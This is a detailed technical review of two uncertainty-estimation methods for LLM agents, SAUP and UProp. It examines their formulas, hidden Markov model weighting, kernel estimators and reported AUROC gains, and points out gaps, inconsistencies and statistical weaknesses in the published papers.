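### Inquiry drift and the inference gap

The weights come from two distances between pieces of text:

$$D_a^n = \text{Dis}(Z_n, Q), \qquad D_o^n = \text{Dis}(A_n, O_n)$$

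Inquiry drift, $D_a^n$, compares the question with the trajectory up to and including step $n$. The inference gap, $D_o^n$, compares the action at step $n$ with the observation it returned. TRACER, by Tayebati and colleagues, reuses both symbols. Its $D_o$ for an agent's action is still the distance between the action and its observation, but its $D_a$ measures how closely a turn repeats earlier ones.

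Zhao and colleagues illustrate drift with an agent asked whether drinking coffee can help with weight loss. The agent looks up caffeine and metabolism, then other properties of coffee. Next it looks up appetite suppression and reads that many appetite suppressants lose their effect over time. It then checks whether weight-loss programmes use coffee, finds that some do, and concludes that coffee "is an effective way to lose weight". Zhao and colleagues mark this answer as wrong. The step uncertainty is low throughout. The drift is low for the first two steps, moderate at the third and high at the fourth, then low again when the agent answers.

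Averaging the step uncertainties would miss this failure, and so would using only the last step's uncertainty. In another example from the paper, which is easier to detect, a homeowner asks whether camera footage of a neighbour entering the garage can be used in court. The agent says yes after two searches, overlooking privacy law and the rules of evidence. Uncertainty is high in the middle of this run, so any method that includes the middle steps could catch the error.

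Weighting may not be enough to catch the coffee failure. Zhao and colleagues give the levels only in words, but if each of the five steps has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the weights are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1, weighting raises the score from 0.1 to 0.179. A run that stays on course but has an uncertainty of 0.2 at every step scores 0.2, so it still ranks as riskier. Because the formula multiplies uncertainty by weight, a weight can only enlarge uncertainty that is already there. If the agent is almost certain of a bad step, with an uncertainty of 0.01, even a weight of 10 raises it only to 0.1.

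Their example of the inference gap concerns drinking water and concentration. At the third step, the agent searches for how water compares with other ways to improve attention. The result is that caffeine works faster, but long-term hydration still helps. The agent then reasons that water must be ineffective, and answers no. The gap is high at the third step, where the result moved on to caffeine. They label the gap as low at the next thought, even though that is where the agent misreads the result. This follows from the definition, which compares an action with its own result and doesn't cover how the agent then interprets that result.

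### Measuring distance with a reading-comprehension model

To compute the distances, Zhao and colleagues use RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions that includes some with no answer in the passage. Such a model takes a question and a passage, picks out the words that answer the question, and gives them a score. Zhao and colleagues do not name the particular model they used, but one widely available model of this kind is deepset's *roberta-base-squad2*. In an example from its documentation, the input is a request for a popular programming language and two short sentences, in English and German, stating that Python is one. The model outputs "python" with a score of 0.574.

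The SAUP preprint uses "the inverse of the score" as the distance, which could mean one minus the score or one divided by it. For a score of 0.574, the results are 0.426 and 1.74, which are not too different for this purpose. For a score of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 100. If the distance is one divided by the score, a single unhelpful search result could determine the score of the entire trajectory.

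A more basic worry is that this kind of model measures how well a text answers a question, which is different from how far the text has strayed from the question. Early in a good run, the agent has not found the answer yet, so the score would tend to be low and the drift high. A run that plainly states a wrong answer may get a high score and low drift. For example, by its last step, the San Marco run contained a direct statement that San Marco came first, which is what a reading-comprehension model is meant to find. The model is even less suited to measuring the inference gap, since neither a search command nor its result is normally a question.

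It is also unclear what the observation should be compared with to calculate the gap. In both the preprint and the ACL version, the algorithm compares it with the action. In the text, however, the comparison is with "thinking/action" in the preprint and with the thought in the ACL version. In the San Marco run, the agent searched for "San Marco" and the observation was about San Marco in Venice, so the observation matches the action well. The thought was about finding a board game, so comparing the observation with the thought would be more likely to expose the mismatch.

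### From distances to hidden states

The simplest weight is the sum of the two distances. The full version of SAUP, SAUP-HMMD, first passes the distances through a hidden Markov model. In this model, the agent at each step is on a correct, moderately deviated, or highly deviated trajectory. This state cannot be observed directly, but the distances give noisy evidence of it.

The model has three ingredients: the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from each state to each other one, and the distribution of distances that each state tends to produce. Because distances are continuous, Zhao and colleagues use Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell curves, for the third. The state probabilities then follow from a recursion:

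$$\alpha_i(t) = b_i(t) \sum_j A_{ji}\,\alpha_j(t-1)$$

Here $A_{ji}$ is the probability of moving from state $j$ to state $i$, and $b_i(t)$ is the likelihood of the distances measured at step $t$ given state $i$. Dividing each $\alpha_i(t)$ by the sum over all states gives the probability of state $i$. The recursion is standard, and *A hidden Markov model for unsupervised EEG-based tracking of auditory attention* (2026), for instance, uses it to track a listener's attention from brain recordings.

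An invented model shows what it does. To keep the arithmetic simple, distances are small, medium or large.

| | Correct | Moderately deviated | Highly deviated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Next state, if now correct | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Next state, if now moderately deviated | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Next state, if now highly deviated | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
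| Probability of small distances in this state | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Probability of large distances in this state | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Suppose the distances are small at step 1 and large at steps 2 and 3. After step 1, the correct state has a probability of 0.933. After step 2, the three probabilities are 0.455, 0.320 and 0.225, so the correct state is still the most likely. After step 3, they are 0.150, 0.302 and 0.548, so it takes two large distances in a row to make "highly deviated" the most likely state. A weight based on distance alone would jump at step 2.

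Because the model takes earlier steps into account, it can also give a high weight to a step whose distances are low. Zhao and colleagues show a run in which the agent is asked for the birthplace of the senator for the first of 62 districts in a state senate. Its searches fail, so it looks up Barack Obama instead and answers Honolulu. At the last step, the drift and the gap are both low, and a plain-distance weight would be small, but the state is still highly deviated because nothing has put the agent back on course. How long a bad state lasts depends on the transition probabilities. In the invented model above, a fourth step with small distances would be enough to bring the probability of the correct state back to 60%.

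### Training the hidden Markov model

In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues compute the distances on training examples, label the hidden states by hand, and train the hidden Markov model with the Baum-Welch algorithm. They don't adequately explain why they combine hand labels with Baum-Welch, which is meant for cases where the states are unknown. The algorithm estimates the model's parameters from the measurements alone, by repeatedly guessing the states and refitting the parameters to the guesses. If every step has a label, they could instead count how often each state follows another and fit a distance distribution to the steps in each state.

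The labels might be used to initialize Baum-Welch, or to decide afterwards which of the three fitted states is the "correct" one, since the algorithm doesn't name the states. These procedures can produce different models. Zhao and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the annotators label, which is the hidden states in the preprint's method section but the situational weights in the limitations sections of both versions. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), who introduce a later propagation method in *UProp*, describe SAUP as training the model to predict the weights, and object that it needs ground-truth labels from the domain where it will be tested.

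### Turning states into weights

The hidden states are categories, but the formula needs numbers. In the ACL version, Zhao and colleagues write that the inferred states "serve as situational weights", but neither version lists the values. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 would be a natural choice, and so would 0, 1 and 2, which is how software usually numbers three states. If the weights started at 0, every step on a correct trajectory would have zero weight, so a run that stayed correct throughout would score zero however unsure the agent was.

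The spacing between the weights can also affect the AUROC, because it can change how runs are ranked. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor cannot. Take two three-step runs with an uncertainty of 0.2 at every step. The first is on a correct trajectory until it becomes highly deviated at the last step, and the second is moderately deviated throughout. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for correct, moderately deviated and highly deviated steps, the first run scores 0.383 and the second scores 0.400. Raising the highest weight from 3 to 5 increases the first run's score to 0.600 and leaves the second at 0.400, which reverses their ranking.

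Even with the weights fixed at 1, 2 and 3, there are several ways to apply them. The invented run with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, combined with the invented hidden Markov model, gives three different scores:

- Taking the most likely state at each step, given the steps so far, produces weights of 1, 1 and 3 and the score of 0.404 from before.
- Averaging the weights by the state probabilities produces 1.07, 1.77 and 2.40, and a score of 0.431.
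- Using the whole run to judge each step produces weights of 1, 3 and 3, because the bad third step makes it likelier that the agent was already off course at the second. The score is 0.635.

SAUP's algorithm collects all the distances before it computes any weights, which would allow the last of these, but the weights would then be unavailable while the agent is still working.

### Variants that need no labels

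Three simpler variants do not use the hidden Markov model. SAUP-P gives more weight to steps closer to the final answer. SAUP-D uses the plain distances, $W_n = D_a^n + D_o^n$. SAUP-PD combines position and distance, "with a factor for better balance". The full version did best of the four on most of the nine combinations of model and dataset that Zhao and colleagues tested.

The SAUP paper gives no formula for the position weights, and the obvious candidates make the score depend on run length in different ways. If the weight is the step number, a run with an uncertainty of 0.2 at every step scores 0.43 with three steps and 0.78 with six. The score then grows with length, which raises its AUROC where long runs fail more often. If the weight is the step number divided by the total number of steps, the same runs score 0.144 and 0.130, so the score falls slightly with length. This weight also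 can't be computed until the run ends, because the total is unknown before then. The paper also doesn't specify the balancing factor in SAUP-PD.

SAUP-D is the most fully described variant. It needs no labels and computes its weights directly from the distances, but it still depends on the method for converting the reading-comprehension score into a distance.

### What a rebuild has to decide

The preprint and the ACL version report the same numbers, to the third decimal, in all three result tables, even though the step-uncertainty formula changed between them. Rerunning the experiments with a different formula would almost certainly have changed some of the numbers. It is unclear from the two papers whether the newer formula more accurately describes what the code always did or is a revision made without new experiments.

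| Part of the method | Preprint, December 2024 | ACL version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Step uncertainty | one average over the tokens of thought and action | average for the thought plus average for the action |
| Distance | "inverse" of the RoBERTa score | RoBERTa, with no conversion rule |
| Inference gap, in the text | observation against thought and action | observation against thought |
| Inference gap, in the algorithm | observation against action | observation against action |
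| Input to the hidden Markov model, in the text | the pair of distances | the pair of distances |
| Input to the hidden Markov model, in the algorithm | their sum | their sum |
| Numerical weight of each state | no values | no values |

If a step has a drift of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the agent is off topic but getting the results it expects. With the values reversed, the agent is on topic but its searches are failing. Both steps have a sum of 1.0, so a model that receives only the sum has to treat them alike. A model that receives both values could learn that one of the situations is more dangerous, but it would have more parameters to estimate from a small labelled set.

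Two more details are missing for every variant. In practice, Zhao and colleagues add "an extra logical term for numerical stability" to the root mean square, but neither version defines it, so the score they evaluated is not exactly the one in their formula. They also do not explain how to compute the inference gap for a final answer, which in the ReAct format returns no observation. One could set the gap to zero or leave the step out, but leaving it out could lose a lot of information, because the final answer is where the agent commits to a conclusion.

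Other researchers have had to fill these gaps themselves. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that no official implementation of SAUP was available, so its team rebuilt the method from the published description. When a baseline's description didn't specify a setting or give a default, the team chose a value using a training split. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues replaced the semantic distances with signals available from the model's API and hand-set weights for different kinds of action.

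Bouchard and Chauhan describe their choices in the most detail, and call the result "SAUP-inspired" controls rather than a faithful reproduction. Their traces contain no separate thoughts, so they score only the action. They measure distance by the angle between sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) instead of with a reading-comprehension model. Their hidden Markov model takes the pair of distances and trains without labels. They then order its three states by average distance and use the expected severity as the weight.

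SAUP also normalises the weights within each trajectory, so that longer runs don't get larger scores. As a result, a run that is highly deviated from start to finish gets the same weights as a run of equal length that stays on course throughout. In the invented three-step run, scaling the weights of 1, 1 and 3 to average 1 lowers the score from 0.404 to 0.242, barely above the unweighted 0.238. Normalising preserves which steps were worst but discards how bad the run was overall, which may be more useful for ranking trajectories.

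## SAUP's reported AUROC gains and where they come from

Although its description has gaps, SAUP beat every single-step score in all nine of Zhao and colleagues' main comparisons. Its AUROC was on average 0.087 higher than the best competitor's. But the gain ranged from 0.006 to 0.188, and about three quarters of the improvement from the situational weights came from one set of 229 questions.

### Three models and three sets of questions

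The agents followed the ReAct format and ran on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o. All three models date from spring 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) and is scheduled to shut down its remaining API versions on January 14, 2027. After that, outsiders will probably be unable to repeat the GPT-4o experiments.

Zhao and colleagues used three question sets:

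- 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which have free-form answers. Human evaluators and ChatGPT graded these answers.
- Ten questions from each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers fields such as law and mathematics. It has 57 subjects, so this comes to 570 questions.
- 229 questions from StrategyQA, whose answers are true or false and whose reasoning steps are not spelled out in the question.

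The agents could search Wikipedia when answering HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions, and Google when answering MMLU questions. For each answer, Zhao and colleagues computed SAUP's score and up to five single-step scores, which they describe as using only the final step. The table shows the best-performing single-step score for each combination, next to the full version of SAUP with the hidden Markov model.

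| Questions | Model | Best single-step score | SAUP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.702 (semantic entropy) | 0.771 | 0.069 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.669 (semantic entropy) | 0.755 | 0.086 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 0.772 (normalised entropy) | 0.778 | 0.006 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 0.555 (normalised entropy) | 0.669 | 0.114 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 70B | 0.605 (semantic entropy) | 0.638 | 0.033 |
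| MMLU | GPT-4o | 0.610 (likelihood) | 0.626 | 0.016 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.599 (semantic entropy) | 0.787 | 0.188 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.610 (semantic entropy) | 0.783 | 0.173 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 0.710 (normalised entropy) | 0.809 | 0.099 |

The average gain was 0.153 on StrategyQA and 0.054 on each of the other two datasets. It was also smaller for stronger models, falling from 0.124 for Llama 3 8B to 0.097 for Llama 3 70B and 0.040 for GPT-4o. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the gain may be even smaller for the much stronger models in use today.

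### What "up to 20%" means

The abstract summarises these results as an AUROC improvement of up to 20%, and later papers repeat the figure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes it as an improvement over baselines that use only the final step.

A 20% improvement could mean a gain of 0.20 in AUROC or a gain of a fifth over the baseline's value. The largest gain in the table, from 0.599 to 0.787, is 0.188 in absolute terms and 31% in relative terms, so the absolute reading fits much better. It fits almost exactly if one counts SAUP-D, the variant that needs no labels, which reached 0.809 on StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B, 0.199 above the best single-step score.

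Relative changes in AUROC are best avoided because chance level is 0.5, not 0. On MMLU with Llama 3 8B, the rise from 0.555 to 0.669 is a relative gain of 21%, but the distance from chance tripled. AUROC is easier to interpret as the share of pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, that a method puts in the right order. On StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B, semantic entropy put about 40 in every 100 pairs in the wrong order, and SAUP about 21. That is a big improvement, but it is the best of nine results. The median AUROC gain was 0.086, less than half the headline figure.

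### Including every step, then weighting the steps

Zhao and colleagues also report three unweighted averages over all steps, which help separate the effect of including every step from the effect of the weights. Normalised entropy is the best baseline for this comparison because SAUP scores each step with a version of it. With semantic entropy as the baseline, the difference would also include the effect of changing the step score.

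The next table shows results for the normalised entropy of the final step, then for the unweighted root mean square over all steps, and then with SAUP's weights added. I assume that the unweighted averages use the same step score as SAUP, which seems likely, although the paper does not say so.

| Questions | Model | Final step only | All steps, unweighted | Added by including all steps | Added by the weights |
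|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.664 | 0.717 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.635 | 0.728 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.010 | −0.004 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 70B | 0.579 | 0.615 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.612 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.030 | 0.203 |
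| StrategyQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.557 | 0.629 | 0.072 | 0.154 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.013 | 0.086 |

On HotpotQA and MMLU, including all steps raised AUROC by 0.044 on average, and SAUP's weights added 0.027. With Llama 3 70B on HotpotQA, more than three quarters of the improvement came from including all steps, which requires no distances, labels or hidden Markov model. On StrategyQA, the weights added more than including all steps did, 0.148 on average compared with 0.038. If the baseline is instead the best single-step score, nearly all of the StrategyQA gain comes from the weights.

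For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the learned weights did not improve AUROC. The unweighted arithmetic mean, geometric mean and root mean square reached 0.781, 0.785 and 0.782, while the learned version reached 0.778. These differences are too small to show that weighting made the results worse.

The choice of average also matters. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 70B, switching from the arithmetic mean to the root mean square raised the AUROC by 0.052, about twice as much as adding the weights did. The arithmetic mean beat normalised entropy in all nine combinations, but it beat the best single-step score in only five, and its average gain over that score across all nine was 0.005. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write that even basic averaging gives significant improvements over single-step scores.

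The arithmetic mean always lies between the geometric mean and the root mean square, so one would expect its AUROC to be in between as well, but it was the lowest of the three in seven of the nine combinations. For Llama 3 70B on HotpotQA, the geometric mean scored 0.714, the arithmetic mean 0.676 and the root mean square 0.728. AUROCs can fall in this order, but the result could also mean that Zhao and colleagues computed the averages in slightly different ways, perhaps because of an extra term that they add for numerical stability but don't define.

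### Why StrategyQA stands out

Zhao and colleagues attribute the large gains on StrategyQA to its difficulty, saying that harder questions take longer to work through and so accumulate more uncertainty. If that were the main reason, the unweighted averages should also do especially well there, since they cover the same steps. But including all steps helped about as much on StrategyQA as on MMLU, and less than on HotpotQA. The paper also doesn't report the agents' accuracy, so it is unclear which questions were hardest for them.

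A simpler explanation is that on StrategyQA, the distances predict failure and the step uncertainties mostly do not. With Llama 3 8B, the unweighted root mean square had an AUROC of 0.584, where chance is 0.5, and the weights raised it to 0.787. Setting every step uncertainty to the same value would show how well the weights predict failure alone, but Zhao and colleagues don't report this test. If the weights alone also reached about 0.79, SAUP would be detecting StrategyQA runs that have gone off course, with little help from the model's own uncertainty. That could still be useful, but it would be a different finding from the one the paper presents.

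SAUP doesn't report a baseline based on run length. Its plot of the StrategyQA results covers runs of two to seven steps, a wide enough range for length to matter. The text used to compute inquiry drift also gets longer at every step. If longer runs tend to have larger distances and fail more often, some of the weights' predictive power would come from length.

The training of the hidden Markov model may also have inflated the results, since neither version of the SAUP paper states whether the labelled examples were separate from the test questions. An annotator who knows that an answer is wrong may be quicker to label the run as deviated. This can't explain most of the gain, though, because SAUP-D, which uses no labels, also did well on StrategyQA.

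StrategyQA's yes-or-no format makes its results harder to interpret. Suppose an agent either finds the right answer or gets lost and guesses. Half of its guesses will be right, so even a perfect detector of lost runs would flag many correct answers. If 30% of all answers are wrong, another 30% are lucky guesses, and the perfect detector has an AUROC of 0.79. If 40% are wrong, its AUROC falls to 0.67. SAUP's 0.787 with Llama 3 8B would be close to the limit in the first case. In the second, it would be above the limit, which would imply that many of the errors were not guesses. Knowing the agent's accuracy would help to tell these cases apart.

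### How much could be chance

Zhao and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but one can estimate the sampling error from the number of questions. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC $\theta$. With $n_w$ wrong and $n_c$ correct answers, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_w\,n_c}}$$

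$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers both have higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. $Q_2$ is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than two randomly chosen correct ones. Both depend on the distribution of the scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that the approximations $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$ work well for a range of distributions.

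If half of the 229 StrategyQA answers are wrong, SAUP's AUROC of 0.787 has a standard error of 0.030, and semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.599 has a standard error of 0.037. If only a fifth are wrong, SAUP's standard error rises to 0.042 because there are fewer wrong answers to rank. Bouchard and Chauhan resampled tasks to compute 95% intervals in their own experiments, which used 50 to 200 tasks per dataset, and the intervals typically extended 0.10 on either side of the estimate.

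Treating the two AUROCs as independent gives a standard error of 0.048 for their difference, so the gain of 0.188 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.28. The true interval is probably narrower, because both scores rank the same answers and a lucky selection of questions tends to help both. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to correct for this, but the correction needs the individual scores, which the SAUP paper doesn't provide.

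By the same rough calculation, again assuming that half the answers are wrong, five of the nine gains are more than three standard errors from zero: those for both Llama models on HotpotQA and StrategyQA, and for Llama 3 8B on MMLU. The gain for GPT-4o on StrategyQA is 2.2 standard errors from zero, or 1.6 if a fifth of its answers were wrong. The other three gains are no more than about one standard error from zero. For example, the gain for GPT-4o on HotpotQA is 0.006, with a standard error of about 0.015.

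More questions would be needed to tell whether the small gains are real. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on an AUROC of 0.80. Detecting a difference of 0.10 requires 36 to 142 cases in each group (here, wrong and correct answers), depending on the type of data and how closely the two scores agree. Detecting a difference of 0.02 requires 909 to 3,709. The StrategyQA set is therefore about large enough to detect gains of 0.10, but even the 2,000 HotpotQA questions are barely enough for 0.02.

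These calculations account only for variation in which questions were chosen. Agents can also answer the same question differently on another run, and a hidden Markov model trained on other examples would produce different weights. The paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much either affects the results.

### The missing baselines for GPT-4o

Another weakness of the GPT-4o comparisons is that they leave out predictive entropy and semantic entropy, which Zhao and colleagues say are unavailable because the model's API restricts access to internal information. Semantic entropy was the best single-step score in five of the six Llama comparisons, so SAUP was compared with weaker baselines on GPT-4o.

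It is not obvious why these scores were unavailable. The paper reports likelihood and normalised entropy for GPT-4o, so token probabilities were available. Semantic entropy also requires several sampled answers, which any API can provide.

On HotpotQA, semantic entropy beat the next-best single-step score by 0.038 with Llama 3 8B and 0.034 with Llama 3 70B. With a similar lead on GPT-4o, it would have scored about 0.81, above SAUP's 0.778. The same adjustment on StrategyQA would reduce SAUP's gain from 0.099 to about 0.07. On MMLU it would change little, because semantic entropy had almost no advantage there.

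### Beyond ranking answers

Even where the gains are real, the resulting scores may be too weak to act on. SAUP's AUROC on MMLU was between 0.626 and 0.669, which means it misordered 33% to 37% of pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and an operator is willing to check 20% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.65, the operator would catch 38% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for random checks. At 0.787, SAUP's result on StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B, the operator would catch 61%.

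Zhao and colleagues evaluated SAUP only by AUROC, which does not measure calibration. They did not test whether a method for converting SAUP's scores into probabilities on one question set would also work on another.

The SAUP experiments also only compared the uncertainty scores with the graded answers. No agent stopped, searched again or handed a question to a person because its score was high, so the results don't show whether using SAUP would reduce errors or how many unnecessary checks it would cause.

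The three tasks used to test SAUP all involve looking things up and answering a question. A wrong search wastes a step but changes nothing outside the trajectory, and the final answer is easy to grade. Agents that book flights or edit files face different risks, and the distance between the question and the text so far may be a poor guide to whether they are on track to complete the task. *From Sequence to Structure* tested its own reimplementation of SAUP on multi-turn agent tasks and reported AUROCs from 0.486 to 0.890, depending on the model and benchmark.

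## UProp: estimating the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

UProp, which Duan and colleagues released in June 2025, runs the agent many times and measures how much its decisions vary, whereas SAUP gets its weights by comparing pieces of text. Unlike SAUP, UProp doesn't need labelled trajectories, a requirement Duan and colleagues object to, but it needs about a hundred times as many model outputs as one ordinary run. In their tests, its average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than that of plain entropy computed from the same samples.

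### Intrinsic and extrinsic uncertainty

Suppose an agent is looking for a file and doesn't know which of two directories it is in. The agent picks one at random and then works confidently in that directory. Given the first decision, the second is always the same, so an uncertainty score for the second step alone would be zero. But someone who hadn't seen the first decision couldn't predict the second.

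Duan and colleagues split the uncertainty of a decision into two parts. Intrinsic uncertainty is the spread of the decision given everything that came before it, which is what ordinary single-step scores measure. Extrinsic uncertainty is the part inherited from earlier decisions. They define it as mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. In the example, the second decision has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, if the first decision is unknown and 0 if it is known, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.693. It would be 0 if the agent ran the same second command whichever directory it had picked.

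With $y_t$ for the decision at step $t$, $x$ for the task, $H$ for entropy and $I$ for mutual information, the split is

$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)}_{\text{intrinsic}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1}, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)}_{\text{extrinsic}}$$

This standard identity holds exactly. Duan and colleagues then add up these totals over all steps and treat the sum as the entropy of the whole trajectory, but that entropy is the sum of the intrinsic parts alone. In the two-directory example, the agent in effect flips one coin, so the trajectory has an entropy of 0.693. The step totals add up to 1.386 because the coin flip is counted twice, as intrinsic uncertainty at step 1 and as extrinsic uncertainty at step 2.

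The paper's first theorem, that UProp's total converges to the trajectory entropy with enough samples, therefore fails whenever decisions depend on each other. The sum could still be useful for ranking, because counting early uncertainty again at each later step may well help predict failure, but only experiments can show that it does.

### Sampling ten decisions at every step

Exact mutual information is out of reach because the number of possible combinations of earlier decisions grows exponentially with the number of steps. UProp explores only a few paths:

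1. Sample ten possible decisions for the first step.
2. Pick one of them at random, carry it out and read the result.
3. Sample ten decisions for the next step given that history, pick one, and continue until the agent finishes.
4. Repeat the whole process until there are ten trajectories.

A separate run, in which the model always writes the most probable token, provides the answer that Duan and colleagues grade.

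The ten samples at each step are enough to estimate the intrinsic part, for which UProp uses predictive entropy. The extrinsic part is harder to estimate because it depends on what the agent would have done next if its earlier decision had been different, and the agent followed only one of the ten decisions. UProp therefore estimates the extrinsic part from how similar the other nine decisions were to that one.

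### The kernel formula

For an earlier step $i$, the estimate of what it passes on is

$$\hat{I}_i = -\log \sum_{n=1}^{N} K(d_n), \qquad K(d) = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-d^2/2}\right)^{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples and $d_n$ is the distance between the $n$-th sampled decision and the one the agent followed. The Gaussian kernel $K$ is a bell curve that gives more weight to decisions closer to the one the agent followed. With ten samples, and ignoring a constant factor, the weight is 1 for an identical decision, 0.64 at a distance of 0.3 and 0.04 at a distance of 0.8.

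Duan and colleagues compute the distance by fuzzy string matching on the actions, ignoring the longer reasoning text. They don't specify how they turn the similarity into a distance, but the natural choice would be one minus the similarity, with similarity scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent samples ten commands. Six are identical, including the one it follows. Of the other four, three are at a distance of 0.3 from the followed command and one is at 0.8. The weights add up to 7.95 and the constant factor is 0.000102, so the estimate is −log(0.000102 × 7.95) = 7.12. If the nine other commands were all at a distance of 0.8, the weights would add up to 1.37 and the estimate would be 8.88. If all ten commands were identical, the estimate would be 6.89.

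The last of these numbers, 6.89, should be 0, since an agent that always makes the same decision has no uncertainty to pass on. The error comes from the constant factor and the missing division by the number of samples. With the printed formula, it grows from 1.14 with two samples to 87.3 with a hundred, which contradicts the paper's second theorem, that the estimate converges. Subtracting 6.89 turns the three estimates into 0.23, 1.99 and 0, which make more sense. The code behind the experiments may make a similar correction, but the paper doesn't mention one.

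### What remains of the mutual information

The formula contains only distances between decisions at the earlier step. UProp approximates the unknown distribution of the next decision as a multiple of the known one, so the two cancel and the later decision drops out. UProp therefore cannot distinguish an early choice that affects later steps from one that does not.

In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, an agent looks for a program called "echo-love" on a Linux machine. It tries the command "which", gets an empty result, and then finds several copies with "find". If the agent had been unsure whether to start with "which" or "find", it would probably have ended up with the same list either way, so an observer could have learned little about its last decision from its first. UProp would still add that initial uncertainty to the extrinsic uncertainty of every later step.

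Without the constant, the estimate is roughly the negative logarithm of the share of samples that resemble the decision the agent followed. Averaged over many runs, this is about the entropy of the earlier decision, which is the highest value the mutual information could have. UProp in effect assumes that all the uncertainty about an earlier decision carries over to later steps, so the extrinsic uncertainty can only accumulate along a trajectory, even if the agent checks its work and corrects a mistake.

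The second theorem assumes local smoothness: a small change in an earlier decision changes the distribution of the next one only slightly. This is hard to believe when string matching determines which changes count as small. In an example from the prompts for HotpotQA, the agent searches Wikipedia for "High Plains" and learns only that the name refers to two different regions. It then searches for "High Plains (United States)" and gets the elevation it needs. The two search commands are about 70% similar by a common measure, so the second would get a weight of 0.64 relative to the first, although they lead to quite different next steps. The assumption provides no information about decisions that are far apart, but UProp gives them almost no weight, as if they could never have led to the same next decision.

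Duan and colleagues also assume a deterministic environment, in which the same decisions always lead to the same observations, so they can leave the observations out of the formulas. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed copy of Wikipedia or a freshly started Linux container, but not for live web search or a conversation with a customer, where some of the variation between runs comes from outside the agent. The kernel formula would miss that variation.

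### How the length normalisation changes the score

Because extrinsic uncertainty accumulates, longer trajectories would get higher scores regardless of how well the agent was doing. UProp corrects for this with a division. If $u_t$ is the intrinsic and $e_t$ the extrinsic uncertainty at step $t$, the score of one trajectory is

$$U = \frac{\sum_t (u_t + e_t)}{\sum_t (1 + e_t/u_t)}$$

This removes much more than the length bias. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean of the intrinsic uncertainties, with $u_t + e_t$ as the weights. The inherited uncertainty therefore affects only how much each step counts, and it cancels out if the intrinsic uncertainty is the same at every step.

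Suppose an agent is unsure at the first step of a three-step run and confident afterwards, with intrinsic uncertainties of 3, 1 and 1. If nothing is inherited, the score is their ordinary average, 1.67. If the first step passes on 1.99 to each of the other two, the score falls to 8.98/6.98, or 1.29. A propagation method should flag this kind of run, but passing on the uncertainty lowers its score because it shifts weight to the two confident steps.

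As printed, UProp mostly gives more weight to later steps, somewhat like SAUP's position-based variant. That could help for reasons unrelated to inherited uncertainty. Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (*Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, 2026) found that on retrieval and interactive tasks, the last step's score worked better on average than the mean or maximum score over the trajectory.

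By default, UProp averages only over sampled trajectories that end in the same answer as the graded run. If two of the ten reach that answer, the score depends only on those two, even though the disagreement of the other eight would be a useful warning. Duan and colleagues also don't explain what happens when no sampled trajectory ends in the graded answer, which could be common on hard tasks.

### Results on Linux tasks and StrategyQA

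Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models from 2024 and early 2025. The models worked as agents on AgentBench-OS, a set of 144 Linux command-line tasks, and on 200 StrategyQA questions, for which they could search Wikipedia. For baselines, the researchers computed seven single-step scores from the same samples and averaged each score over the steps. Predictive entropy had the highest average AUROC of the seven on both benchmarks.

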